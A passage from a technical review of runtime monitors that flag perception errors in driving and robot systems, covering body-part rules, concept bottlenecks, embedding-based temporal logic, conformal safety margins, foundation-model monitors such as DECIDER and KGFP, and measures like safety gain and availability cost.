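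For EfficientDet, the monitor could reach a recall of 98% with a precision of 60%, which may be barely better than flagging every image. Flagging every image gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of images that are faulty. The study reports only one such share, 27.7%, which appears to be Mask R-CNN's. EfficientDet's was probably much higher. Its monitor scored at best 0.993 on a measure that strongly favours recall, and flagging every image would earn the same score if about 58% of the images were faulty. The monitor's precision would then be only about two percentage points higher than that of flagging every image. For Mask R-CNN, the best F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 0.47, compared with 0.43 for flagging every image.

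The rule looks more useful with a high threshold. For EfficientDet, at least 95% of the alarms could then be correct, although the monitor caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. Such a monitor could add a few reliable warnings to a system that has other ways of finding missed people.

Fuzzy logic helped mainly when the threshold was untuned. At the default of 0.5, EfficientDet's F1 score was 0.42 with yes-or-no logic and 0.50 with product logic, a type of fuzzy logic. With the best threshold for each, the F1 score was 0.75 for both.

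A second rule, that a person should have at least one visible body part, targets false detections. Its AUROC was 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and nearly 0.99 for EfficientDet, yet the best F1 scores were only 0.25 and 0.12. False detections of people were rare, at 1.6% and 0.03% of boxes, so most alarms were false.

The researchers also used the rule to find patterns in the errors. In the images that violated it most clearly, Mask R-CNN tended to draw boxes that were too small around people whom an obstacle visually split in two. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. A developer could add more training images of both kinds.

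### Detecting body parts as objects

A developer with more labels can train a network to detect body parts directly. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) uses eight parts: head, torso, upper arm, lower arm, hand, upper leg, lower leg and foot. The network draws a box around each part, and the monitor compares these boxes with the boxes around whole people.

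The monitor flags a possible missed person when no person box covers enough of a body part. For example, if the required share is 50% and a head box has an area of 500 pixels, a person box must cover at least 250 pixels of it. If the nearest person box covers only 100, the monitor raises an alarm and marks the head as the location of the error. The monitor also flags a possible false detection of a person when a person box contains no body part.

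The researchers compared three arrangements, each with three detector designs, on 11,691 MS COCO images. In the baseline, a second, separately trained person detector checked the first. In the next, a separate body-part detector did the checking. In the last, a single detector learned to detect people and body parts together. For images in which the detector missed a person, the table gives the share on which the monitor raised a missed-person alarm.

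| Detector design | Second person detector | Separate part detector | One joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| YOLOX | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% | 42% | 52% |

Two detectors trained for the same task mostly missed the same people. Giving the checking network a different task helped far more than training another copy of the detector. Precision stayed between 77% and 87% in all nine cases.

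For each monitor, Schwaiger and colleagues counted the missed people it found and subtracted the body parts it reported where there was nobody. The part-based monitor's net result was up to nine times the baseline's. They summarise this as a reduction in missed people by a factor of up to 9, but the number of people who remained undetected did not fall to a ninth, and about half of the images with a missed person still triggered no alarm.

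False alarms would also be a problem in a car. The joint detectors raised false alarms on 3% to 6% of the images in which nobody was missing. At ten images a second, a rate of 4.5% would mean a false alarm about every two seconds. Requiring a body part to appear without a person in several successive images could reduce false alarms but would delay the warning.

The detectors in this study were fairly weak. They learned from only 13,483 images and missed at least one person in about a third of the test images. The test also used only images with people whose boxes covered at least 2,247 pixels, or about 47 by 47. A pedestrian 100 metres away can be less than half that height in the image, and a hand or foot would be only a few pixels across.

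### Concepts that the network must use

A concept model attached to the side of a detector shows that the features contain information about legs, but not that the detector uses it. A concept bottleneck addresses this by changing the network's structure. The method forces the network to base its prediction on concepts that people can understand, which experts usually choose in advance (MIT, *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, 2026).

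A small bottleneck network could check whether a detector's boxes are plausible. It would score concepts such as "head" and "torso" in the part of the image inside each box, and accept the label "pedestrian" only if the scores supported it. An engineer could then see which concept caused a rejection. The check would not catch objects the detector missed, because they have no box.

Researchers at MIT and Motional, a company that develops driverless taxis, have applied the idea to the planner, the network that chooses a car's path. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. According to Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026), they trained it on 130 million driving scenes with labelled concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". They inserted the concept layer before the planner's final stage, so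 the planner can choose a path only through these concepts. The car displays the concepts as it drives.

On a private test track, a Motional car kept stopping when it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed it was braking because it had recognised the cyclist. But the cyclist concept was almost inactive, and the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The car stopped only because a separate emergency braking system took over at close range. Once the driver knew this, he could slow down earlier or switch to manual control.

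This case reveals a fault in the planner but does not prove that the car's sensors or object detector missed the cyclist. The emergency system reacted, so at least one part of the car had detected an obstacle. A monitor that checked only the detector's boxes might have found nothing wrong. Comparing those boxes with the planner's concepts could expose such a fault, because the detector would output a box for the cyclist while the planner's value for the cyclist concept stayed low.

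The planned path towards the cyclist confirms the fault. The low score alone would be weak evidence. Centrum.cz reports that CW-Net recognised bicycles less accurately than other concepts, so the score might have been low even if the planner had taken the cyclist into account.

In another case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. CW-Net showed a high score for a stopped vehicle, although there was none. The researchers removed the cone to test whether it was the cause, and the car stopped in the same place again. At a passenger pick-up area, the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car relative to the parked vehicles, the score fell and the car drove on. These two tests support the explanations better than the display alone, because someone changed the scene and watched what the car did.

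Track tests and simulations also showed that the explanations helped people predict what the car would do. CW-Net is therefore useful to a safety driver or an engineer, but these results do not measure how well an automatic alarm based on the concepts would work. The study covers only one type of planner, and several of its authors worked for Motional.

### Using reference images in a rule

Concept models need labelled examples of every concept, and a new rule may need a new concept. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define a concept with one or more reference images instead. To monitor whether a robot's gripper is empty, an engineer supplies pictures of an empty gripper. A pretrained network, called the encoder, converts these pictures and the current camera image into embeddings, and the monitor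 measures the distance to the nearest reference:

δ(z) = min over g of ‖z − z_g‖

Here z is the embedding of the current image and z_g is the embedding of reference image g. The statement "the gripper is empty" is true if the distance δ(z) is at most a threshold ε. The calculation is similar to a nearest-neighbour novelty monitor's, but the reference images give the distance a specific meaning. Engineers can combine these statements with temporal logic operators such as "always" and "eventually".

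In one of the study's examples, ε is 0.409 and the rule requires the gripper to stay empty. Over four successive images, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting each from ε gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. Because "always" requires the condition to hold in every image, the lowest margin decides the result. The rule fails at the fourth image, in which the robot has grasped an object.

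The threshold matters a great deal, and Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to choose it. One uses labelled recordings to find the value with the best F1 score. The other, conformal prediction, limits how often the monitor fails to recognise the concept. For each labelled recording, the program finds the image that shows the concept but lies farthest from the references, and notes its distance. It sorts these distances and sets ε to the k-th smallest, where

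k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

for n recordings and an accepted failure rate of α, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 recordings and α = 0.1, k is 18. If a new recording comes from the same conditions as the others, there is at least a 90% chance that the monitor will recognise the concept whenever it appears.

This guarantee does not limit how often the monitor reports a concept that is absent. That is acceptable for a hazard such as "obstacle ahead", where a false alarm is usually less dangerous than a missed obstacle. The same method would be unsafe for a concept such as "road clear", because a looser threshold makes the monitor more likely to report a blocked road as clear.

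The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car in a simple two-dimensional world. For rules about reaching or avoiding a place, the monitor had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85. For the rule about reaching a goal, switching to the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

On three tasks with simulated robot arms, the average F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for two monitors that check for unusual embeddings. The score was 0.96 for picking up and placing an object but only 0.59 for sorting coloured blocks. One of the other two monitors did better on the pick-and-place task, with 0.99.

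The last test used recordings of real robots at work. The monitor had an average F1 score of 0.81 and identified the correct order of steps in four of five recordings. It failed on the recording whose steps had the most similar encodings. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL scored 0.39. This was the small version, with 2 billion parameters, from a model family released in 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

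None of these experiments involved a car on a real road. A robot's camera usually shows a small workspace in which a grasped object changes much of the picture. On a street, a distant pedestrian may fill a few hundred of a million pixels, so her presence might hardly change the embedding of the whole image. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the encoder separates the relevant concepts, and that people cannot yet fully interpret the method's statements. An engineer who reads the distance 0.427 may therefore not know which part of the picture produced it.

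### Predicting safety margins from images

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict safety margins from images, so its internal numbers have a physical meaning from the start. One such margin is the space in front of a vehicle minus the minimum it needs. A positive margin means the condition holds.

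Evaluating a rule then takes simple arithmetic. "Always during the last few steps" takes the lowest margin in that period, and "at least once" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two results, and "or" takes the higher. If a robot must stay 1 metre from pedestrians and its last three distances were 2.1, 1.6 and 1.3 metres, the margins are 1.1, 0.6 and 0.3 metres, so the margin for "always" is 0.3 metres.

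The network's predictions contain errors, so the monitor subtracts an allowance q from the margin it calculates. If q is 0.2, the margin of 0.3 becomes 0.1 and the monitor certifies the situation as safe. If q is 0.4, the result is −0.1 and the monitor reports "uncertain". Conformal prediction sets q from the network's errors on recordings where the true margins are known. At a randomly chosen moment in a new recording from the same conditions, the true margin then has at least a 90% chance of being at or above the monitor's result.

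An operator may want to change the rules after the system enters service, so Hoxha and colleagues train the network on a set of building blocks that the operator can combine with "and" and "or" without retraining. Their example has seven conditions, five time periods and the two operators "always" and "at least once", which makes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 building blocks. Storing the margins of all seven conditions at each of 17 time steps would take 119 numbers. They prove that the building blocks are the smallest representation that supports every such combination, given certain restrictions on how the monitor calculates results.

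They compared this design with a "rolling" monitor, which predicts only the seven current margins and stores earlier ones. This makes prediction easier, but the allowance must cover the worst error over the whole period. In a simulated crossroads with pedestrians, the rolling monitor needed an allowance of 0.21 for a rule covering the shortest period, compared with 0.33 for the building blocks. For the longest period, it needed 2.25, compared with 0.56.

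The second test used driving data from Waymo, with 567 test scenes of 8.8 seconds each. The researchers drew overhead views of 64 by 64 pixels from the recorded positions of vehicles and other road users, so the network did not have to detect them in camera images. The results show only how well it can judge margins once another system has located everything.

Both monitors met the 90% guarantee on the Waymo data, but the guarantee still allows dangerous mistakes. For one safety-critical rule, which held 96% of the time, the building-block monitor certified 85% of all moments as safe, and 98.5% of these certificates were correct. Yet it also certified 31.9% of the moments in which the rule was broken. It could still meet the target because the guarantee covers all moments together, and the rule was broken in only about 4% of them. The rolling monitor wrongly certified 10.4% of the moments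 in which the rule was broken, but it certified fewer moments overall, 72%.

Hoxha and colleagues also report that neither monitor issued a false certificate for a rule about changing lanes. That rule held at almost every moment in the test data, so the monitors could almost never have issued one.

A stronger version of the guarantee covers every moment in a recording at once. It produced no false certificates on any rule, but its larger allowance made the monitor much more cautious. For one rule about space in front of the car, which almost always held, the building-block monitor certified 64% of moments instead of 97%. A car that braked whenever the monitor was uncertain would brake needlessly for more than a third of the drive.

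### When the concept disappears with the person

The rule that body parts belong to people can fail to raise an alarm if the detector's features do not register the person at all. Suppose someone in dark clothes stands at an unlit roadside. If the score for "body part" is 0.05 and there is no person box, the fuzzy alarm is 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05. The rule is almost fully satisfied because the network has detected neither a body part nor a person.

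Such a monitor can therefore catch a missed person only when the network fails late, after registering a leg but before drawing a box. Schwalbe and colleagues' results on two detectors fit this explanation. The rule worked better on the weaker EfficientDet than on Mask R-CNN, where missed people left fewer traces in the concept maps. If the pattern holds for other networks, improving a detector will reduce the benefit of a monitor that uses its features.

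Using a separate network does not fully solve the problem. In experiments by Schwaiger and colleagues, the joint detector revealed more of the people it had missed than a separate part detector did, even though it used the same features for people and parts. One likely reason is that a half-hidden person can be hard to recognise as a whole while a hand or foot remains easy to see.

The result was the opposite for false people. With a separate part detector, the monitor raised an alarm on 9% to 21% of the MS COCO images that contained a false person, but with the joint detector it did so on only 2% to 6%. A network that mistakes a coat stand for a person may also find a head and arms on it, in which case the monitor detects no contradiction. However, joint training also reduced the number of images with a false person by 36% to 46%.

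Developers can measure this weakness before they deploy a monitor. They can collect labelled images of people whom the detector missed and count how often at least one body-part score stays high. Separate counts for darkness, fog and partly hidden people would show which kinds of missed detection the monitor can catch. An overall average could hide the fact that the monitor works well for people behind parked cars but hardly ever at night.

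Errors by the concept detectors cause further false alarms. If each of five part detectors wrongly reports a part in 2% of images, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will do so in 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% of images. Adding concepts to a rule can therefore help the monitor catch more missed people, but it can also cause more false alarms.

The rules can be wrong too. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that assumptions about anatomy may protect some people less than others. For example, a rule that every pedestrian has two visible legs would cast doubt on a correct detection of a wheelchair user with a blanket over their knees. If the monitor deletes doubtful detections, this person will be missing from the planner's input.

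## Can a pretrained foundation model supply the knowledge?

Engineers cannot foresee every exception to a rule such as "a person has visible legs". A foundation model may already contain regularities that nobody wrote down. Researchers have used these in monitors as lists of descriptive phrases, embeddings to compare with the detector's features, and the model's direct assessment of a scene.

### Descriptions from a language model

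A classifier can pick up an irrelevant clue during training. If most photographs of water birds show water, the classifier may learn to recognise the water and then fail on a duck in a field. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) describes a second classifier, meant to catch such failures, that relies on the bird's own appearance.

The researchers first prompted GPT-3, a language model, for 100 two-word phrases about the feet, beak, feathers and other visible features of each kind of bird. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, converts each phrase into an embedding. The second classifier takes features from an early layer of the original classifier, processes them through its own later layers and produces an embedding that can be compared with those of the phrases. A class scores highly if the image's embedding points in a similar direction to the embeddings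 of that class's phrases. The researchers trained this classifier on labelled images, as they had the original.

In operation, the monitor measures how far the two classifiers disagree:

d = −Σ p_c log q_c

Here p_c is the probability that the original classifier gives to class c, and q_c is the probability that the second classifier gives to it. A high d triggers an alarm. For example, d is 1.47 if the original gives "water bird" 0.9 and the second classifier gives it 0.2, but 0.33 if both give it 0.9.

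On a bird dataset with misleading backgrounds, DECIDER caught 61% of the original classifier's errors and accepted 86% of its correct answers, compared with 49% and 80% for a monitor that used the entropy of the original's own probabilities. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect alarms and 0 for alarms unrelated to errors, was 0.46 for DECIDER and 0.28 for entropy. The second classifier was also more accurate than the original on these birds (82% against 75%), so a developer could have used it instead. On distorted versions of CIFAR100, the second classifier was slightly less accurate than the original, but comparing the two still caught more errors than the best baseline.

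Language explains only part of the advantage. On ordinary CIFAR100 images, DECIDER scored 0.53 and entropy, a simple uncertainty measure, scored 0.51. The researchers had trained the second classifier with blended and distorted copies of the images. When they left these copies out, the score fell to 0.27, so the phrases alone made a worse monitor than entropy on that dataset.

The choice of phrases also matters. Removing five phrases at random from each bird's list lowered the correlation from 0.45 to 0.33, and adding five from the other class lowered it to 0.34. Both correlations were still higher than entropy's. But five phrases are a small part of a list of about 100, so the drop may partly reflect variation between training runs.

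CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing them with phrases. When Subramanyam and colleagues replaced the second classifier with CLIP itself, the correlation fell from 0.46 to about zero. They attribute this to CLIP's features differing too much from the monitored classifier's. They do not report CLIP's accuracy in this test, so CLIP's own mistakes or badly scaled probabilities could also be responsible. Either way, general knowledge about birds predicted this classifier's errors only after the researchers fitted it to the classifier's features.

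DECIDER can also suggest why a prediction failed. A program reduces the weight of individual phrases until the second classifier gives the same answer as the original. When the original classifier called a cat a dog, the program reduced the weight of "thin whiskers", which suggests that the original had ignored the whiskers. Engineers can read these explanations, but the researchers show selected examples and do not measure how often the explanations are right.

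DECIDER can reject most correct answers on new kinds of image. With sketches for training and photographs for testing, one version of the monitor caught 98.5% of the errors but also rejected 88.5% of the correct answers. DECIDER also needs a label to check, so it cannot detect objects that the perception model missed.

### Comparing a detector with DINO

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) introduces KGFP, a monitor for people the detector misses, which needs no phrases. It compares the features of YOLOv8, an object detector, with an embedding from DINO, a vision model that learned from images without human labels. Zimmermann and colleagues present KGFP as, to their knowledge, the first framework that predicts failures on safety-critical objects such as people. Schwalbe and Schwaiger's body-part monitors already had that aim, so the newer element is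 the use of DINO.

YOLOv8 represents an image on three grids, with 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, which help it find small, medium and large objects. A fusion network exchanges information between the grids, enlarges the coarser ones to 80 × 80 and adds all three together. DINO converts the whole image into a single list of 768 numbers. The fusion network mixes information from this list into YOLOv8's features through cross-attention, which updates each part of one representation using information from another.

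An encoder then condenses the fused features to 64 numbers, e_d, and a separate encoder condenses the DINO list to 64 numbers, e_w. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (e_d · e_w) / (‖e_d‖ ‖e_w‖)

The score is 1 if the two encodings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if encodings had two numbers instead of 64, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a score of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (0, 5) would have a score of 0.80. The monitor accepts an image if the score is above 0.843, which means an angle of less than about 32 degrees, so it would accept the first pair and raise an alarm for the second.

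To train the encoders, the researchers ran YOLOv8 on MS COCO photographs that contain people. They labelled an image "unsafe" if the detector missed at least one person and "safe" if it found everyone, matching boxes at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5. Training treats (1 − s)/2 as the probability that the image is unsafe, which pulls the encodings together for safe images and pushes them in opposite directions for unsafe ones. YOLOv8 and DINO do not change. KGFP thus learns to predict errors, as loss predictors do, but also uses information from DINO.

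### Recall among the accepted images

The researchers used 90% of 64,115 COCO training images to fit the encoders and the remaining 10% to choose the threshold, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They then ran the monitor on 2,693 other COCO photographs and six collections of unusual images called COCO-O, and measured the detector's recall of people in the images the monitor accepted.

Most of the simpler monitors in the comparison use novelty scores, such as nearest-neighbour distance. Another, ViM, measures how much of an embedding lies outside the main patterns of the training data. DINO-ViM applies this method to DINO's embeddings instead of YOLOv8's features. DINO-MLP is a group of small networks that predict missed people from the DINO embedding alone.

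| Images | Detector alone | With KGFP | Best simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 69.1% (DINO-MLP) |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 15.4% (DINO-ViM) |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% (ViM) |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 33.4% (DINO-MLP) |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% (nearest neighbour) |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% (ViM) |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% (nearest neighbour) |
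| Average of the six unusual sets | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% (nearest neighbour) |

KGFP clearly outperformed the other monitors on ordinary photographs. On unusual images, it beat the nearest-neighbour monitor by an average of only 1.4 percentage points, and simpler monitors did better on sketches and handmade objects. On the weather images, which matter most for a car, the detector still missed 28.6% of the people in accepted images.

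The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% "on both ID data and novel visual domains", where "ID" means images like those in training. But in the results table, no unusual set reached 85%, and the average was 34.2%.

The 84.5% is the recall among accepted images. KGFP never changes the detector's output, so it does not help the system find more people. The 56.6% reduction in overlooked people that Zimmermann and colleagues describe is the fall in the miss rate among accepted images, from 35.7% to 15.5%. Everyone in a rejected image depends on the fallback. Rejecting crowded scenes, where a detector is likely to miss somebody, would also raise recall among the remaining images.

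The size of this drawback therefore depends on the share of images the monitor rejects, which the paper does not report. The false positive rate of 5% covers only images in which the detector made no mistake. If 500 of 1,000 images contained a missed person and the monitor rejected 350 of those, it would also reject about 25 (5%) of the other 500, for a total of 37.5% of all images. The paper defines a measure of correct decisions on whole images at this threshold but gives no results for it.

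Recall can rise from 64.3% to 84.5% only if the rejected images contained at least 24% of all the people in the test set, though the two recall figures don't set a minimum for the share of images rejected. The 24% minimum assumes that the detector missed all of the people in those images. The true share is probably higher, because images with a missed person often contain other people whom the detector found.

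The threshold could also work differently in deployment. The researchers chose it on images from YOLOv8's own training set, where the detector probably makes fewer mistakes than on new images. They then applied it unchanged to the unusual images, and the paper does not give the resulting false positive rates.

### How much DINO contributes

Most of the baselines were novelty monitors, which learned only from safe images, whereas KGFP also learned from thousands of images labelled as failures. This put the novelty monitors at a disadvantage unrelated to DINO. On ordinary photographs they scored between 65.1% and 65.5%, barely above the 64.3% expected from rejecting images at random. This result is expected from Guérin's argument, because the detector's errors on familiar images need not look novel.

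Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and consider DINO-MLP a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same labels. It reached 69.1%, so a description of the whole scene gives only a little information about which people YOLOv8 will miss. Adding the detector's features raised the result to 84.5%.

But that comparison shows the value of YOLOv8's features, not of DINO. The paper doesn't test whether DINO improves on the detector's own features, which would require training a monitor on the same labels with YOLOv8's features alone. If that monitor also reached about 84%, DINO would be adding almost nothing on ordinary photographs.

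The researchers did test other parts of the design. Without any attention modules, recall fell to 82.3% on COCO and 31.1% on the unusual images. Replacing the angle with a small network that learns to compare the encodings gave 83.7% on COCO and the same 34.2% on the unusual images, so using the angle improved recall by at most 0.8 points. Differences of this size may be noise, because the version with DINO scores 84.5% in the main results and 85.1% in a comparison of foundation models.

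In that comparison, the researchers replaced DINO in turn with DINOv2, a later version, and with CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from images and text. All four models scored between 84.4% and 85.1% on COCO. On the unusual images, SigLIP did best, with 35.2%, and CLIP did worst, with 32.6%, although it was the largest model. The researchers suggest that DINO is more sensitive to partly hidden people and odd poses than models trained on captions, but a lead of less than a point is weak evidence for this.

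### Whether an unfamiliar image must trigger an alarm

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that if either the detector or DINO encounters something new, the angle between their encodings will widen and the monitor will raise an alarm. They base this on the fact that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of

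σ = 1 / √n

For n = 64, σ is 0.125. The threshold of 0.843 is about 6.7 standard deviations above the average, so two random encodings would practically never pass.

The calculation is right, but an unfamiliar image does not produce random encodings. Both encodings come from the same image, through encoders trained together. Cross-attention also mixes DINO's information into the detector's encoding, so a mistake by DINO can affect both encodings. If both networks miss a person in the dark, both may represent the image as an empty road, which the encoders have learned to treat as safe.

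The cartoon results are evidence against the claim. If new kinds of image produced random encodings, the monitor would reject almost every cartoon. But it accepted some, and the detector missed about four in five of the people in those it accepted.

### Judging the driving instead of the detector

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether a car is behaving sensibly when familiar objects appear in misleading places. For example, a car might brake for a stop sign printed on a billboard, or drive over a fire hose because the hose resembles flat debris.

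The monitor works in two stages. First, the model, Qwen3.8-27B, views up to 2.5 seconds of video ending before the car's decisive action and chooses what a careful driver should do: continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then gives the model a sentence describing what the car did, for example that it slowed from about 45 mph to a complete stop. A written rule defines which actions fit each choice. If the model chose "continue" and the car stopped, the result is an anomaly.

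Cosmos 3, a model that produces synthetic driving scenes, generated 235 short videos. Of these, 110 showed wrong behaviour and 125 showed appropriate behaviour.

| | Single-stage monitor | Two-stage monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Wrong behaviour detected | 53.6% | 77.3% |
| Appropriate behaviour accepted | 92.8% | 88.0% |

The two-stage monitor missed 25 cases of wrong behaviour instead of 51, but raised 15 false alarms instead of 9. Adejumo and colleagues also counted errors by type when they marked the best moment for a decision by hand. The monitor then caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are the errors more likely to kill someone.

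The model's weakness is in judging the scene. When its expectation was acceptable, the comparison with the car's motion was correct in 180 of 181 cases. However, the comparison rule treats "continue" and "slow" as interchangeable, so a car that keeps its speed where it should slow down passes the check.

Some of the monitor's success came from a human-written instruction in the prompt to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them. Adding this instruction raised the single-stage monitor's accuracy from 62.1% to 74.5%, a larger gain than the two-stage design brought. The researchers chose the wording from more than 30 versions by testing them on the same 235 clips, so it would probably help less on new ones. After further training on the clips, accuracy reached 93.6% when the test clips were variants of scenes used in training, but only about 73% on new groups of scenes.

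This type of monitor detects perception errors only indirectly, through the car's behaviour. If a car correctly identifies a fire hose but drives over it anyway, the alarm is correct even though the detector made no mistake. A detector may also miss a pedestrian on the pavement without affecting how the car drives, and the monitor then raises no alarm. If that pedestrian steps into the road, the error shows in the car's motion only after the car should have started braking.

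Judging behaviour covers the whole chain from sensor to planner, so it could catch faults that no check on the detector's boxes would find. But the method is far too slow to intervene in an emergency like the Tempe crash. The median time for a verdict was 46.9 seconds, even on an H200, a data-centre processor.

### Warning a robot before it gets too close

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, on real recordings from a mobile robot. Each model had 7 to 8 billion parameters and no training for the task. The models viewed 2 to 32 successive images and classified the situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In half of the 96 configurations, they also received data on the robot's motion and its distance from obstacles.

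The recordings contained 34,912 images, labelled from physical contact and measured distances. For one robot, "unsafe" meant an obstacle less than 0.35 metres away. No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe images, or about 15 of 1,419. The highest overall accuracy was 73.4%, hardly better than the 71.6% achieved by labelling every image "safe".

Even the configurations with distance readings almost never detected the unsafe images. The researchers had left the numerical limits out of the prompt because these would have revealed how they had labelled the images. A written rule that compared the laser distance with 0.35 metres would reproduce that robot's labels almost by definition. Where a sensor measures the hazard directly, a general-purpose model is a poor replacement for such a rule.

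The models did better at warning in advance. Farooq and colleagues treated the answer "potentially unsafe" as a warning and calculated how much notice the robot needs:

T = reaction time + speed / braking rate + safety margin

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and has a reaction time and a safety margin of half a second each. It needs at least 2 seconds of warning to stop in time. The researchers counted a warning as actionable if it met this minimum and exceeded it by no more than a set interval. With an interval of 5 seconds, a warning would be actionable for this robot if it came 2 to 7 seconds before the event.

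The recordings included 86 unsafe events. The two configurations that missed the fewest each gave some warning before 84 of them (97.7%), but no configuration gave an actionable warning for more than 19 (22.1%). The configuration that reached 19 warned too early for 49 events, warned too late for 11 and gave no advance warning for 7.

The figure of 97.7% is weak evidence of foresight. A monitor that warned continuously would reach 100%, and the study does not report how many warnings were false alarms. One of the two configurations with the highest coverage classified only 54% of all images correctly, which suggests that it often warned about safe situations. Confidence did not reliably identify correct answers. Qwen's answers tended to be right when its confidence was high, but InternVL with camera images alone showed the opposite pattern, most strongly with long image histories.

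These models are small by current standards, so the results do not show what a larger model could do. The results also concern danger rather than perception errors, so a robot 0.3 metres from a wall counts as unsafe even if its detector has located the wall perfectly.

### Does a foundation model contain usable knowledge?

The argument for calling these models knowledge-guided is that they cover cases nobody specified by hand. Nobody gave DINO a list of body parts or wrote a rule for every object that might appear on a billboard. A foundation model can also represent the scene differently from the detector. Like Schwaiger's separate part detectors, DINO learned a different task from the detector it helps to check.

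However, engineers cannot read the knowledge that DINO contributes. They cannot tell from a safety score of 0.80 which person the detector missed, where that person is or which image feature lowered the score. If KGFP performs poorly for wheelchair users, engineers have no written assumption to correct. They have to notice the pattern in test results, collect more images, retrain the encoders and test again.

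The methods differ in how much of their knowledge people can inspect. In DECIDER, an engineer can read the phrases and delete a wrong one, although the link between a phrase and the image still depends on learned embeddings. In the driving monitor, people can inspect the rule that compares expected and actual behaviour, and the model also writes out reasons for its expectation. But Adejumo and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their accuracy figures are not evidence that the reasons are sound.

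A foundation model's errors may also not be independent of the detector's. The two models may have learned from similar photographs, or even some of the same ones, and none of these studies measures how often they fail on the same inputs. KGFP's cross-attention makes independence harder to assess because it mixes the two sides of the comparison.

The amount of computation needed at runtime depends heavily on the design. DECIDER runs its language model before deployment. KGFP has to run DINO as well as the detector on every image it checks, and Zimmermann and colleagues expect this to add significant delay, though they did not measure it. They suggest checking only every few images, which would save computing time but could delay an alarm.

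Whether learned regularities count as knowledge depends partly on the definition of knowledge, but two of the experiments give evidence about their practical value. CLIP alone could not predict a classifier's errors, and DINO alone predicted few of a detector's. Both models became useful only after researchers had combined them with the monitored network's own features and trained the result on labelled images. Engineers who use a foundation model can therefore avoid writing rules about the world, but they still have to find out where their own detector fails.

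## How should a monitor's accuracy be measured?

KGFP's main score is the recall of people among accepted images, so it excludes everything the monitor rejected. A fuller score must count both the errors the monitor misses and the correct outputs the system discards. The team that introduced the idea of out-of-model-scope inputs has proposed three measures that do this.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

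*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures of what happens after the system acts on the detector's output. The safety return S(x) adds up a safety score for each of the moments that follow, with a very low score for a collision. The mission return M(x) adds up progress towards the goal in the same way.

Both returns depend on who is in charge. Write f for the detector alone, fm for the detector with its monitor, and * for a perfect detector. The three measures are then

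SG = E[ S_fm(x) − S_f(x) ]

RH = E[ S_*(x) − S_fm(x) ]

AC = E[ M_f(x) − M_fm(x) ]

where E is the average over all situations in the operational design domain (ODD), weighted by how often each occurs. Safety gain (SG) is the danger that the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the danger that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the progress that the system loses. SG and RH always add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored detector.

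Nobody can calculate these averages exactly, because that would require a model of the whole world and the right answer for every input. Engineers use a labelled test set and simpler returns instead. The simplest version treats every image separately. An image gets a safety return of 0 if the detector is wrong and the monitor stays silent, and 1 otherwise. It gets a mission return of 0 if the detector is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. On n images, the measures become

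SG = errors caught / n

RH = errors missed / n

AC = correct outputs rejected / n

The earlier monitor catches 40 of a detector's 50 errors in 1,000 images and rejects 95 correct outputs, so its SG is 0.040, its RH is 0.010 and its AC is 0.095. Dividing SG by the error rate of 0.05 gives its recall of 80%. The system accepts 1 − SG − AC = 86.5% of the images, and 0.010 / 0.865 = 1.2% of those are wrong, compared with 5% without the monitor.

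These figures are for one detector in one setting. Guerin and colleagues warn that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another model or application.

### What the area under the ROC curve hides

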